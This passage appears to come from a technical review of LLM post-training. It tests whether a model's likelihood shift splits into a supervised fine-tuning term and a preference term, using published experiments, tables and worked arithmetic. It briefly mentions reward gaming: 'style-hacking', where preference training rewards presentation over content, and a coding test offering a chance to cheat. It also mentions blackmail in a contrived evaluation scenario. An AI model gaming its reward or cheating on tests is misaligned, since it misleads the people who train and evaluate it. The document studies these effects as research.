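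The problem is easier when the reward is known exactly. In one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-large on film reviews and used a sentiment classifier as the true reward. Some of their reinforcement-learning runs optimised the classifier's score directly. If the two-term account is right, the difference in log π2 − log π1 between two continuations of the same review should equal their difference in reward divided by β. They plotted each run's average reward against its average divergence, which shows how efficiently training worked but not whether individual texts satisfy this equation.

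### Measuring the terms with released checkpoints

Some developers publish the intermediate models. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) uses Olmo 3 7B, a family with open checkpoints from every training stage. With such a family, the measurement requires no training:

1. Collect several answers to each prompt, including some by people and some by each of the models.
2. Compute the log-probability of every answer under the base, SFT and preference-tuned checkpoints.
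3. Subtract to get the change at each stage, and compare these changes only between answers to the same prompt.

Chat models normally receive the prompt wrapped in markers that show who is speaking, and a base model may never have seen those markers. If the SFT model gets the markers and the base model gets plain text, the instruction term will include the effect of the different formatting. If both get the markers, part of the instruction term may reflect how poorly the base model handles them. A sensible check is to do the calculation both ways and see whether the ranking of the answers changes. For a model that also had reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, π2 should be the checkpoint before that stage.

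*Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* uses the checkpoints to test how reliably a detector recognises 600 texts generated with eight variants of the model. Accuracy was 97.33% for the base model and 100% for the variants trained with DPO or trained for extended reasoning. Each variant generated its own texts, so these figures measure how recognisable a model's writing is, not how much the probability of a given text changed at each stage.

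Ren's experiments, which tracked log-probabilities through SFT and DPO, come closer to testing this, because the total change over each stage is the quantity in question. But the SFT examples came from a preference dataset, so the two stages did not have separate kinds of data. The missing test is to compute both terms from released checkpoints and compare each with an independent rating. Neither Ren's experiments nor the two-model studies by Wu and Liu and their colleagues did this.

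### Splitting by prompt instead of by stage

In *REAR*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also split a reward in two, but they need only one model. They run an already fine-tuned model on a question with and without a statement of the user's preferences. In their opening example, a user asks for enjoyable ways to study mathematics and says they dislike games. A list of games would answer the question but ignore the preference.

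Write x for the question and p for the stated preference. Their proposition is that the model, when it sees both, maximises

r(x, p, y) = r0(x, y) + α × rp(x, p, y)

where r0 is a question-related reward, rp a preference-related reward and α an unknown weight. The proof assumes that the model is optimal for some reward under each prompt. It then defines rp as the difference between the two rewards, divided by α. Summed over a whole answer, and leaving out terms that are the same for all answers, this gives

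α × rp = β × [log π(y | x, p) − log π(y | x)]

Such an rp always exists, just as a pair of models always has an implicit reward. The proposition is therefore always true, but it does not show that rp measures how well an answer satisfies the user.

The formula is useful because it lets Zhang and colleagues change the weight on the preference when choosing between answers. Their score, also called REAR, is

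log π(y | x) + λ × [log π(y | x, p) − log π(y | x)]

The user chooses the weight λ, which is unrelated to the λ of the SFT problem. At λ = 1, the score is the model's ordinary log-probability given the preference. Suppose a list of games has log-probability −45 without the preference and −46 with it, while a suggestion to form a study group has −50 without it and −48 with it. The list of games scores higher at λ = 1 (−46 to −48), but the study group scores higher at λ = 20, the paper's usual setting (−10 to −65).

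They used the score to pick the best of 16 sampled answers, and in a tree search that scores an answer as the model writes it. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on PrefEval, a benchmark of conversations in which users reveal preferences. In the greedy column, the model writes one answer by always taking the most probable token. In the self-judged column, the model rates its own 16 answers.

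| Task | Greedy | Best of 16, self-judged | Best of 16, REAR | Tree search, REAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit preference | 67.0 | 69.0 | 74.1 | 77.7 |
| Implicit preference, four options | 71.5 | 74.7 | 78.2 | 78.6 |
| Implicit preference, free answer | 12.0 | 12.9 | 16.2 | 19.1 |

With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, tree search raised the score for explicit preferences from 74.6 to 86.4. Gains were small on two other benchmarks, at most 1.5 points out of about 75 on one and 0.10 on a base of 2.97 on the other.

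Varying λ gives better evidence that rp reflects the preference. As λ increased, a judge model gave the chosen answers higher marks for respecting the preference and lower marks for helpfulness. The judge's marks don't depend on the algebra, so the result could have been different.

A test on mathematics problems is harder to interpret. Accuracy rose from 74.6% to 82.6% when the stated preference was for rigorous, double-checked work, but was 74.8% when it was for a writer of creative fiction. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the score works only if the preference suits the task. However, the model also saw the preference while writing the 16 candidate answers, so the comparison doesn't separate the preference's effect on those answers from its effect on which one the score selected.

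REAR can separate its two parts by deleting the preference from a prompt and running the model again. A training stage can't be removed from a finished model in this way, so splitting the effect by stage requires the saved checkpoint.

The parts themselves are also different. The question-related reward absorbs the reference model's log-probability and everything the model learned during fine-tuning about answering questions, so it mixes pretraining, V and R/β. If the two-term formula holds for both prompts, the bracket in the REAR score is, up to a constant,

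[log π0(y | x, p) − log π0(y | x)] + [V(x, p, y) − V(x, y)] + [R(x, p, y) − R(x, y)]/β

A stated preference can thus affect the answer through all three stages of training. A base model already continues a text differently after reading that someone dislikes games. Doing what a user asks is a form of instruction-following, which the two-term account assigns mainly to V. Even if preference optimisation had changed nothing, so that R/β was the same for every answer, REAR's preference-related reward could still be large.

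## Does each stage change what its term is named for?

Saved checkpoints can show how much each stage changed a text's probability, but not whether the change concerned formatting, opinions or something else. Wu and colleagues label the SFT part "style and format" and the preference part "value and preference". If these labels describe what the stages do, SFT should mostly change how answers look without changing the judgements in them, and preference optimisation should do the opposite. Researchers have tested both predictions, mostly by examining models' outputs or internal activations.

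### The surface-style hypothesis

The idea that fine-tuning mostly teaches style is older than the two-term account. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which says that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which format to use with users. If so, a few examples should be enough for alignment. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMa model on 1,000 prompts and answers, with no preference stage. On 300 test prompts, crowd workers rated its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Google's Bard's in 58%, and those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%.

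This shows that a few good examples can have a large effect, but not that they teach only format. Thirteen of the training prompts were toxic or malicious, and the researchers wrote answers that partly or fully refused them. The trained model then responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, and deciding what to refuse is more a matter of values than of format.

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* offered more direct evidence by comparing token rankings. Across 1,000 examples, the aligned model's token was the base model's top-ranked token at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The tokens outside the top three were often words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", and the two models differed most near the start of an answer. *Nudging* (2024) repeated the measurement on other models and found more disagreement where the base model was uncertain.

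*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* compared three pairs of base and aligned models. One aligned model had been through both stages, and the other two had been through SFT only. In all three pairs, 5% to 7% of tokens shifted, and the same words shifted often. This fits the label for V, but it doesn't suggest that the preference stage adds a different kind of change.

Counting tokens also understates changes in content. The paper classes refusals and safety disclaimers as stylistic, but a single "sorry" at the start can turn an answer into a refusal. Every later token may then be the base model's first choice, because the model is now continuing a refusal. The count doesn't measure the likelihood shift either. If the probability of "sorry" rises from 0.001 to 0.9, the shift grows by 6.8. It would grow by about as much if 24 tokens that were already the first choice each rose from 0.6 to 0.8.

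Later work found that SFT can teach more than style. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned base models on increasing numbers of examples. In mathematics and multi-step question answering, formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling. They also trained Llama 3 8B on either LIMA's 1,000 general examples or 1,000 mathematics problems. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the general model solved 14.7% of problems and the mathematics model solved 46.5%. But GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the general model's answer 84.4% of the time and the mathematics model's only 0.24% of the time.

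That result fits neither label well. SFT improved the substance of the answers, while the better-presented answers won a preference judgement even though most were wrong. Raghavendra and colleagues call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

A more recent version of the hypothesis no longer emphasizes style. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) examines how long a program must be to get a given performance out of a model. For SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 7B, pretraining made strong performance possible, but typically only with programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After fine-tuning, far shorter programs were enough. So fine-tuning makes existing abilities easier to use, which could apply to reasoning as much as to format.

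### Supervised fine-tuning and expressed values

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia and colleagues tested directly whether SFT leaves a model's values unchanged. They defined a model's value on a topic by the stances it takes when answering questions about that topic. Their test set has 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. At each checkpoint the model wrote five answers per question, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. The model's stance on a topic is the average of these probabilities, and its drift is the change in that average over a training stage. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand, with 92% agreement.

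Researchers trained four base models (Llama 3 3B and 8B, and Qwen 3 4B and 8B) on either WildChat or Alpaca, which developers use to teach general instruction-following, not opinions. With WildChat, the smaller Llama's probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and was near its peak after only 9% of the training steps. With Alpaca, the probability of a neutral answer rose by just 0.01, while that of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. These differences match the training data. Of the examples related to the test topics, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive.

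Part of this drift could still be a change in format. WildChat's answers come from conversations with GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides, and a stock phrase about having no opinions is arguably both a style and a stance. Some of the drift may also come from the model starting to answer the question at all, a problem Bhatia and colleagues tried to reduce by adding "Response:" to the base models' prompts. But neither explanation accounts well for Alpaca's move towards support, so "style and format" is too narrow a label for what SFT changed here.

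Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) reports a similar pattern in much larger models. The company's interpretability team fine-tuned pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini's SFT data, then compared them with the production models, which had also gone through later stages. The two behaved very similarly on moral dilemmas, unsafe requests, unnecessary refusals and a programming task that offered a chance to cheat. Reinforcement learning may still affect safety, because if other models wrote some of the SFT answers after their own preference training, SFT could pass on what those models had learned.

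### What preference optimisation changed

Bhatia and colleagues continued training their SFT models on two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They used DPO, SimPO and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The table shows the drifts on UltraFeedback for support, neutral and oppose, in that order.

| Method | Abortion | Immigration | Climate change |
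|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | +0.05, −0.05, +0.01 | +0.11, −0.10, 0.00 | +0.20, −0.18, −0.01 |
| DPO | +0.07, −0.13, +0.06 | +0.02, −0.12, +0.10 | +0.01, −0.10, +0.10 |
| SimPO | +0.11, −0.10, 0.00 | +0.18, −0.17, −0.01 | +0.27, −0.24, −0.03 |

Bhatia and colleagues call these changes minimal, which is too strong. On immigration, SimPO raised support more than SFT on Alpaca did. But the largest drift on that topic came from SFT on WildChat, even though the preference stage is the one named for preferences.

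They attribute the smaller drifts to the data. In both preference datasets, the chosen and rejected answers mostly took similar stances and differed in length, tone or writing style, so the comparisons carried more information about style than about values.

A reward for style alone can also shift values. Suppose an SFT model gives supportive answers 40% of the time and neutral ones 60% of the time. Half of the supportive answers are well organised, but only a fifth of the neutral ones are. Labellers reward organisation and ignore stance, and the resulting tilt multiplies the probability of every well-organised answer by 11. Before rescaling, the supportive answers add up to 0.20 × 11 + 0.20 = 2.40, and the neutral ones to 0.12 × 11 + 0.48 = 1.80. Support therefore rises from 40% to 57%, so a drift in stance does not prove that R scores stances.

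Bhatia and colleagues tested whether the preference stage could change values when the data consistently favoured one stance. They had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, then made one dataset that always preferred the supporting answer and another that always preferred the opposing one. On immigration, with support preferred, the 3B Llama model's drift towards support was 0.00 under PPO, 0.15 under SimPO and 0.53 under DPO. With opposition preferred, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition. Preference optimisation can therefore change values a great deal, but how much depends on the method as well as the data.

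### Looking for style inside the model

In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to study which internal features preference optimisation relies on. These networks rewrite a model's activations as a small number of active features from a large dictionary. Many of the features have a recognisable meaning, such as code comments or dashes in text.

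Ferrao and colleagues froze Gemma 2 2B and 9B and trained only a small adapter at one layer of each, using SimPO on UltraFeedback. For each token, the adapter can strengthen a feature, weaken it or leave it unchanged, so all the effects of training must pass through features that have descriptions. A language model sorted the features by these descriptions. Style features concerned things like punctuation, lists and markup, and alignment features concerned ethics, safety and honesty.

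The first two rows below give each group's share of the active features before and after training, calculated from the reported relative changes. The other rows give the preference loss, where lower is better. Ferrao and colleagues measured how much each group mattered by switching off the adapter's changes to it.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Style features | 19% → 50% | 12% → 42% |
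| Alignment features | 23% → 13% | 19% → 9% |
| Loss before training | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| Loss with the full adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Loss without changes to style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Loss without changes to alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Loss without either | 5.45 | 4.10 |

In the smaller model, switching off the style changes undid 58% of the improvement in loss, compared with about 1% for the alignment changes. Ferrao and colleagues call this "style-hacking", because the adapter lowers the loss through presentation instead of better content. The evidence is weaker in the larger model, where the style changes accounted for 21% of the improvement and the alignment changes for 6%. More than half of the improvement remained with both switched off.

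They also trained new adapters that could not change style features. The 9B adapter reached a loss of 2.62, almost as low as before, so changing style features was an easy way to lower the loss in that model but not a necessary one. The 2B adapter's loss fell only to 3.90. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, rose from 56.1 to 60.1 for the 2B model and from 62.1 to 62.8 for the 9B model.

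The adapters badly damaged other abilities. Accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics benchmark fell from 53.45% to 7.05% for the 2B model and from 75.73% to zero for the 9B model. Ordinary SimPO training of all the weights also reduced the 2B model's accuracy, to 4.40%, but the 9B model trained this way scored 77.78%. The adapter therefore caused the larger model's collapse, not preference optimisation in general. With the adapter, the 9B model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 also fell, from 34.71% to 0.20%. Ferrao and colleagues suggest that the adapter pushes style features to extremes because SimPO has no KL penalty.

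Wu and colleagues derive R/β from an objective that includes that penalty, which SimPO's objective lacks. The experiment also started from Gemma models that had already been instruction-tuned, rather than from a plain SFT model. The experiment is good evidence that UltraFeedback's comparisons reward presentation, but weaker evidence about what a normal preference stage changes.

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) used similar tools to study SFT and found changes well beyond style. Chopra trained separate copies of Gemma 3 1B on four tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests, and calling software tools. The raw activations hardly changed direction. After training on the sentence task, their cosine similarity to the original model's was still 0.96 at a late layer, where 1 means the same direction,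 but the similarity of the sparse features at that layer had fallen to 0.56.

Chopra then identified the main directions of change and checked which features they switched on or off. For the sentence task, 60% of the affected features at an early layer were about conversational manner or text structure, which is close to what Wu and colleagues mean by style. At the late layer, only 20% were, while 40% were about code, although the task didn't involve programming. After training on refusals, none of the affected features at the late layer were about safety, and 40% were about reasoning.

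These percentages come from very few features, between 10 and 50 for each task and layer. Chopra also concludes that safety training is unusual in changing early layers more than late ones, because 30 features flipped in early layers and 10 in late ones. But the method keeps ten features for each unusual direction of change, so the comparison is between three directions in early layers and one in late layers. The study shows that SFT can alter many kinds of features at once. But the starting model was again instruction-tuned and could already format a chat answer, so the study does not measure the step from a base model to its first SFT model.

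### Names for stages

A defender of the two-term account can reply that "instruction" and "preference" only name the stages and don't describe what the terms contain. On this reading, V is whatever standard the SFT data met, and R is whatever the comparisons rewarded, including length or bullet points.

So most of the evidence above is not an objection. If UltraFeedback's labels favour well-presented answers, a model tilted by R should write better-presented answers. The modest value drifts also make sense, because two stances that win equally often have the same reward, so the tilt doesn't directly favour either.

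This defence is reasonable, but accepting it makes the labels much less useful. A high V no longer means that a text follows instructions well, and a high R no longer means that it reflects values people hold. This problem is separate from the fact that the split is not unique when only the first and last models are available. Even someone with the SFT checkpoint would have to study the training data to know what either term measures.

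For the preference stage, the account still predicts that the log-odds between two answers will change by their difference in reward divided by β, whatever the reward is for. Bhatia and colleagues' results on synthetic data cast some doubt on this. PPO and DPO have the same ideal solution given the same comparisons and β, but PPO left support for immigration unchanged while DPO raised it sharply. They attribute PPO's stability to its KL penalty, yet DPO's objective contains the same penalty. Different values of β or incomplete training could explain the gap, and lowering β did increase the shift under PPO. Whatever the explanation, the preference data alone did not determine how far the model's values would shift.

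The remaining claim about SFT is weaker, because V also includes the habits of any outside source that supplied the example answers. The neutrality that models learned from WildChat looks like one of these habits, which came from GPT-3.5 without anyone needing to select for it.

### Different data, different contents

Because the contents of V and R come from the data, a finding about one training recipe may not hold for another. Training the same base model on WildChat and on Alpaca produced different opinions, and DPO had a small effect with standard preference data but a large one with Qwen's synthetic answers. Google DeepMind warns against applying its result to other model families and says the result may change in future versions of Gemini. Bhatia and colleagues studied only fine-tuning, so their results don't show how much of a model's values comes from pretraining.

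Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that when a model is fine-tuned on narrow data, simple tools can reveal the subject of that data by comparing the model's activations before and after. Broad SFT data is harder to connect to particular traits. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* reports that removing examples with an undesirable property often reduces that property surprisingly little in the trained model. The traits it examines include expressions of negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario. A developer therefore can't assume that V contains only what is visible in individual examples.

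## Does the preference stage's effect depend on the supervised stage?

V and R could each be a fixed function even if their contents come from the data. Training on a given set of comparisons would then add the same R/β to an answer's log-probability regardless of the SFT that came before. This is a stronger claim than saying that the changes at the two stages add up to the likelihood shift, which is true by arithmetic and would hold even if the second change depended on the first stage.

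A direct test would run the same preference stage from two SFT models and compare log π2 − log π1 for the same answers. Most relevant studies report accuracy or win rates instead. These can show that two final models differ, but they are weaker evidence of how individual log-probabilities changed.

### What the tilts predict

The order in which exponential tilts with fixed scores are applied makes no difference, as the Bayesian reading implied. In the three-response example, both orders give probabilities of 0.025 for another question, 0.15 for the plain answer and 0.825 for the well-organised answer. So with the same data and settings, developers should be able to swap the supervised and preference stages without changing the result.

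This prediction requires V to stay the same, including its scale. But Wu and colleagues' SFT problem fixes a standard of quality, and the multiplier λ depends on how far the starting model falls short of it. If the preference tilt comes first, it gives (0.35, 0.10, 0.55), so 65% of responses already answer the question when SFT begins. To reach 90%, SFT has to multiply the odds of an answer by only about 4.8, not 21. The order of the stages therefore matters even in theory, although the well-organised answer is still 5.5 times as likely as the plain one.

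The order of the stages matters much more if SFT makes the model match its data exactly, as it does when the ordinary SFT loss is fully minimized. Suppose the data contain the three responses in proportions of 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30. If SFT comes last, it gives the model these proportions and erases the effect of the preference stage.

| What SFT does | Final model, SFT first | Final model, SFT last |
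|---|---|---|
| Adds a fixed score | 0.025, 0.15, 0.825 | 0.025, 0.15, 0.825 |
| Meets a quality standard of 90% | 0.025, 0.15, 0.825 | 0.10, 0.14, 0.76 |
| Copies its data | 0.025, 0.15, 0.825 | 0.10, 0.60, 0.30 |

In the bottom row, the log-ratios still add up in both orders, but the SFT term is a different function in each. With the question set to zero, SFT contributes 3.04 to both answers when it runs first. When it runs last, it contributes 3.04 to the plain answer but only 0.65 to the well-organised one, because it also removes the 2.40 that the preference stage had added.

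### Running the stages in both orders

In *SRFT*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with SFT and reinforcement learning in both orders and tested the resulting models on five mathematics benchmarks. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH500 | Minerva | Olympiad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1 | 44.8 | 64.8 | 16.5 | 29.6 | 34.0 |
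| SFT only | 21.2 | 53.2 | 83.0 | 37.1 | 42.2 | 47.3 |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) only | 21.2 | 59.3 | 83.6 | 36.4 | 46.6 | 49.4 |
| SFT, then RL | 24.5 | 59.3 | 86.4 | 39.3 | 53.1 | 52.5 |
| RL, then SFT | 10.5 | 40.4 | 73.6 | 32.0 | 30.7 | 37.4 |
| RL, then SFT with a KL penalty | 13.1 | 45.2 | 70.2 | 26.5 | 36.3 | 38.3 |

Ending with SFT gave 37.4%, lower than after either stage alone. Neither a fixed tilt nor exact copying predicts this. With a fixed tilt, the stages would commute, and both orders would average 52.5%. If SFT copied its data exactly, ending with it would give 47.3%, the same as SFT alone.

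Fu and colleagues explain this result by entropy, which was low because reinforcement learning had left the model nearly deterministic. When SFT began, entropy rose rapidly as accuracy fell, then declined and levelled off after about 90 steps. They conclude that reinforcement learning had reduced the model's plasticity, its capacity to learn from further training. This explanation fits the training-dynamics account best, since an optimum doesn't depend on how easily a network can reach it. But longer or differently tuned SFT might still have brought the model back to 47.3%.

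Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training*, offer two theorems on the subject. The first assumes that the SFT model matches its data exactly and that reinforcement learning then applies an exponential tilt. The SFT loss must then rise by

log Z2 − average of R/β over the SFT data

which is never negative. In the example it is 1.39 − 0.72 = 0.67. Niu and colleagues conclude that the two stages cannot be decoupled, but the loss rises by this amount even when the stages are tilts that commute. The theorem shows that the second stage has a cost for the first, not that their order matters.

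The second theorem is that SFT after reinforcement learning lowers the reward. Its proof assumes that reinforcement learning ended at a peak of average reward, so any sizeable move away from it lowers the reward. A KL penalty normally stops training short of that peak. In the example, the average reward is 0.13 after the preference tilt. A later instruction tilt raises it to 0.20, while copying the data lowers it to 0.07.

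Their experiment is more informative. They trained Qwen3-0.6B to judge whether English sentences are grammatical, using the same dataset for both stages. When SFT came last, accuracy dropped sharply and ended at about 67%, slightly below the base model's 69%. A tilt towards correct labels should have raised accuracy. The experiment covered only one small model and one task, but its result agrees with the larger experiment in *SRFT*.

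*Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (Acikgoz, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect for distillation, another way of copying. In the version tested, the student model writes answers, and a larger teacher model's probabilities provide a training signal for every token. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 29.2% accuracy after 200 steps of distillation. A copy first trained with reinforcement learning began distillation at 38.5% and ended at 28.4%, so it lost its initial advantage.

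There is less evidence for preference data. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) found that the DPO loss rises again when SFT follows DPO. They also proved, for a simplified model with fixed features, that on some datasets this sequence ends a constant distance from the best compromise between the two losses, however long each stage lasts. Their DPO-first order isn't a pure reversal, because it begins with a round of SFT on the chosen answers to create the reference model.

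The order of training seems to matter less when both stages are preference stages. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) ran DPO on the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of HH-RLHF in both orders and checked how often the implicit reward, measured against the base model, ranked answer pairs correctly.

| Order | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 57.8% | 61.4% |
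| Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 55.4% | 59.7% |

The second stage weakened the effect of the first in both orders. The average reward margin fell by 24% for harmlessness and by 69% for helpfulness. These drops alone aren't evidence against fixed scores, because the goals conflict and adding a conflicting score lowers the margin in either order. After training on helpfulness alone, the model ranked only 41.1% of harmlessness pairs correctly, which is worse than chance. The final accuracies differ by at most 2.4 points between the two orders, although the margins could still differ.

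### Reinforcement learning after different SFT stages

Most research on how SFT affects the next stage uses rewards for correct answers, not human preferences, so it provides little evidence about whether R reflects what people want. But it avoids one complication, because a program that checks answers applies the same rule whichever SFT model wrote them, while labellers' comparisons can change with the model.

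In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, accuracy after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in accuracy after reinforcement learning. Repeating the SFT data improved a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model's accuracy after SFT for up to four passes, but its accuracy after reinforcement learning stopped improving after two. For Qwen3 4B, repetition raised accuracy after SFT and lowered it after reinforcement learning. Training on only the shortest examples gave quick gains in SFT but a worse final result than training on a random selection.

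A fixed reward can also produce these reversals, so they don't prove that the second term changes with the first. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and any other answer 0. The ideal tilt multiplies the odds of a correct answer to every question by exp(1/β), which is 100 when β is about 0.22. One SFT model always solves half the questions and almost never solves the others, so its accuracy is 50%. A second model solves each question 30% of the time. After the same tilt, the first model still scores 50%, while the second scores about 98%.

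This difference shows up over repeated attempts but not in the average accuracy after SFT. In 16 tries per question, the first model solves half the questions at least once and the second solves nearly all of them. Kang and colleagues found that success over many attempts predicts the final result much better than accuracy on a single attempt. The loss on held-out SFT examples was also a good predictor.

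In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared 19 models on logic puzzles, using different SFT losses followed by identical reinforcement learning. Some models that did better than others before reinforcement learning did worse after it, and results from repeated attempts did not reliably predict these reversals. For example, a loss that used only tokens to which the model already gave a high probability produced the best version of Qwen3-1.7B-Base before reinforcement learning and the worst one after it.

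Their remedy, PEAR, weights the SFT loss by how probable an example's text is under the model in training relative to the model that wrote it. This has a close connection to the two-term account. Take the version with one weight for the whole answer, and suppose the weights come from the base model π0. If a curator filtered the data from the output of a writer w, the weighted loss is lowest when

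π(y) is proportional to data(y) × π0(y) / w(y)

The data distribution is proportional to w(y) exp(V(y)), so the writer's habits, w(y), cancel, leaving π0(y) exp(V(y)) / Z1, the ideal instruction tilt. In practice, PEAR can only approximate this because it limits the size of the weights for stability.

For the puzzles, Qwen3-8B generated the answers, and the filter kept about 100,000 correct ones. In the best case, PEAR raised the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base after reinforcement learning from 13.1% to 38.3%. The models' weights also changed less during reinforcement learning after PEAR than after ordinary SFT. This suggests that SFT prepares a model better when it acts more like a tilt and less like copying, although Zhang, Xu and colleagues justify the method by the mismatch between the SFT data and the model's own output.

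In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025), the second stage recovered some of the accuracy lost in the first. The task was to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the changed test. The table gives accuracy on the changed test.

| Model | Early in SFT | End of SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
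| Llama 3.2 11B | 17.52% | 8.97% | 15.38% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.67% | 17.09% | 19.66% |

Accuracy under the original rules kept rising throughout SFT. Reinforcement learning recovered about three quarters of the accuracy the Llama model had lost on the changed rules and nearly all of what Qwen had lost, but it could not do so once SFT had gone on too long. Jin and colleagues therefore describe reinforcement learning as restoring abilities rather than creating them. If they are right, part of the preference term is a correction to the instruction term, and the size of that correction depends on how much SFT came before it.

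Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, deliberately inserted errors, such as a wrong operator or a missing step, into the SFT solutions for school mathematics problems from GSM8K. This gave 361 SFT datasets, including the uncorrupted one. They trained OLMo-2-1B on each dataset, then ran the same reinforcement learning from each resulting model. In the table, a question counts as solved if at least one of two attempts is correct.

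| SFT data | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 43.61% | 60.71% |
| All solutions corrupted, average | 13.80% | about 60% |
| Eight three-line examples with wrong sums | not given here | 69.30% |
| No SFT | not applicable | 35.00% |

Scores before and after reinforcement learning were almost uncorrelated. Misra and colleagues conclude that SFT mainly teaches the form of a solution, while reinforcement learning finds the reasoning. The eight short examples support this, because they showed the model only a layout.

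A fixed reward term doesn't fit these numbers well, because it should multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same factor from any starting point. The odds roughly doubled with correct solutions but rose about ninefold with corrupted ones. This comparison is rough, because the figures average over questions of different difficulty and allow two attempts.

The result without SFT is harder to explain if training reached the optimum. β was 0.01, so if a correct answer gets a reward of 1, the ideal tilt multiplies its odds by e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. A model at that optimum would solve almost every training question with or without SFT. The trained model solved 35% of the test questions without SFT and 69% after SFT on eight short examples. Poor generalisation to new questions could explain a low score in both cases, but the gap suggests that SFT changed how close training got to the optimum,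 rather than the optimum itself.

Two first stages that produce similar accuracy can lead to different results after reinforcement learning. Acikgoz and colleagues prepared Qwen3-4B-Base with either SFT or distillation, which gave similar accuracy, and then ran the same reinforcement learning for 260 steps. Models prepared by SFT reached 33.4% to 36.8%, and models prepared by distillation reached 38.5% to 43.1%. The two groups' starting entropy overlapped, so the overall variety of their answers does not explain the difference. It may arise because distillation trains the student on text it wrote itself, and reinforcement learning also scores text the model wrote.

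### One training stage or two

If V and R/β are fixed, one round of training on their sum has the same optimum as two rounds. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov et al., 2025) tested something close to this with preference data, using two methods designed to work without a separate SFT stage. Both methods include the SFT loss on the chosen answer. ORPO adds a term that compares the odds of the chosen and rejected answers, while ASFT adds separate terms that raise the probability of the chosen answer and lower that of the rejected one.

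They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and used the same dataset for SFT, so that a separate SFT stage would add no new examples. The scores are win rates in per cent, and those on AlpacaEval 2 are corrected for length.

| Starting model | Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SFT only | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| Base | ORPO | 14.8 | 8.4 |
| Base | ASFT | 14.5 | 7.5 |
| SFT | ORPO | 13.4 | 7.7 |
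| SFT | ASFT | 11.4 | 7.5 |
| SFT | ORPO without its SFT loss | 24.1 | 15.3 |
| SFT | ASFT without its SFT loss | 16.4 | 10.6 |
| SFT | DPO | 23.4 | 17.5 |

A separate SFT stage helped only when the second stage dropped the SFT loss, in which case ORPO did about as well as DPO. When the second stage kept that loss, ORPO and ASFT scored slightly lower on AlpacaEval 2 than when they started from the base model. This is plausibly because the SFT loss keeps pulling the model towards copying the chosen answers while the other term pushes it further. The experiment does not refute the claim about a single optimum, because neither ORPO nor ASFT maximises a reward with a KL penalty.

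Gorbatovski and colleagues also varied the amount of SFT, using between 1% and 100% of UltraChat before the preference stage. No method that started from the base model matched the results after full SFT. But going from 3% to 5% of the data more than doubled the final AlpacaEval 2 score, and using 10%, or about 21,000 examples, was nearly as good on this benchmark as using all of it.

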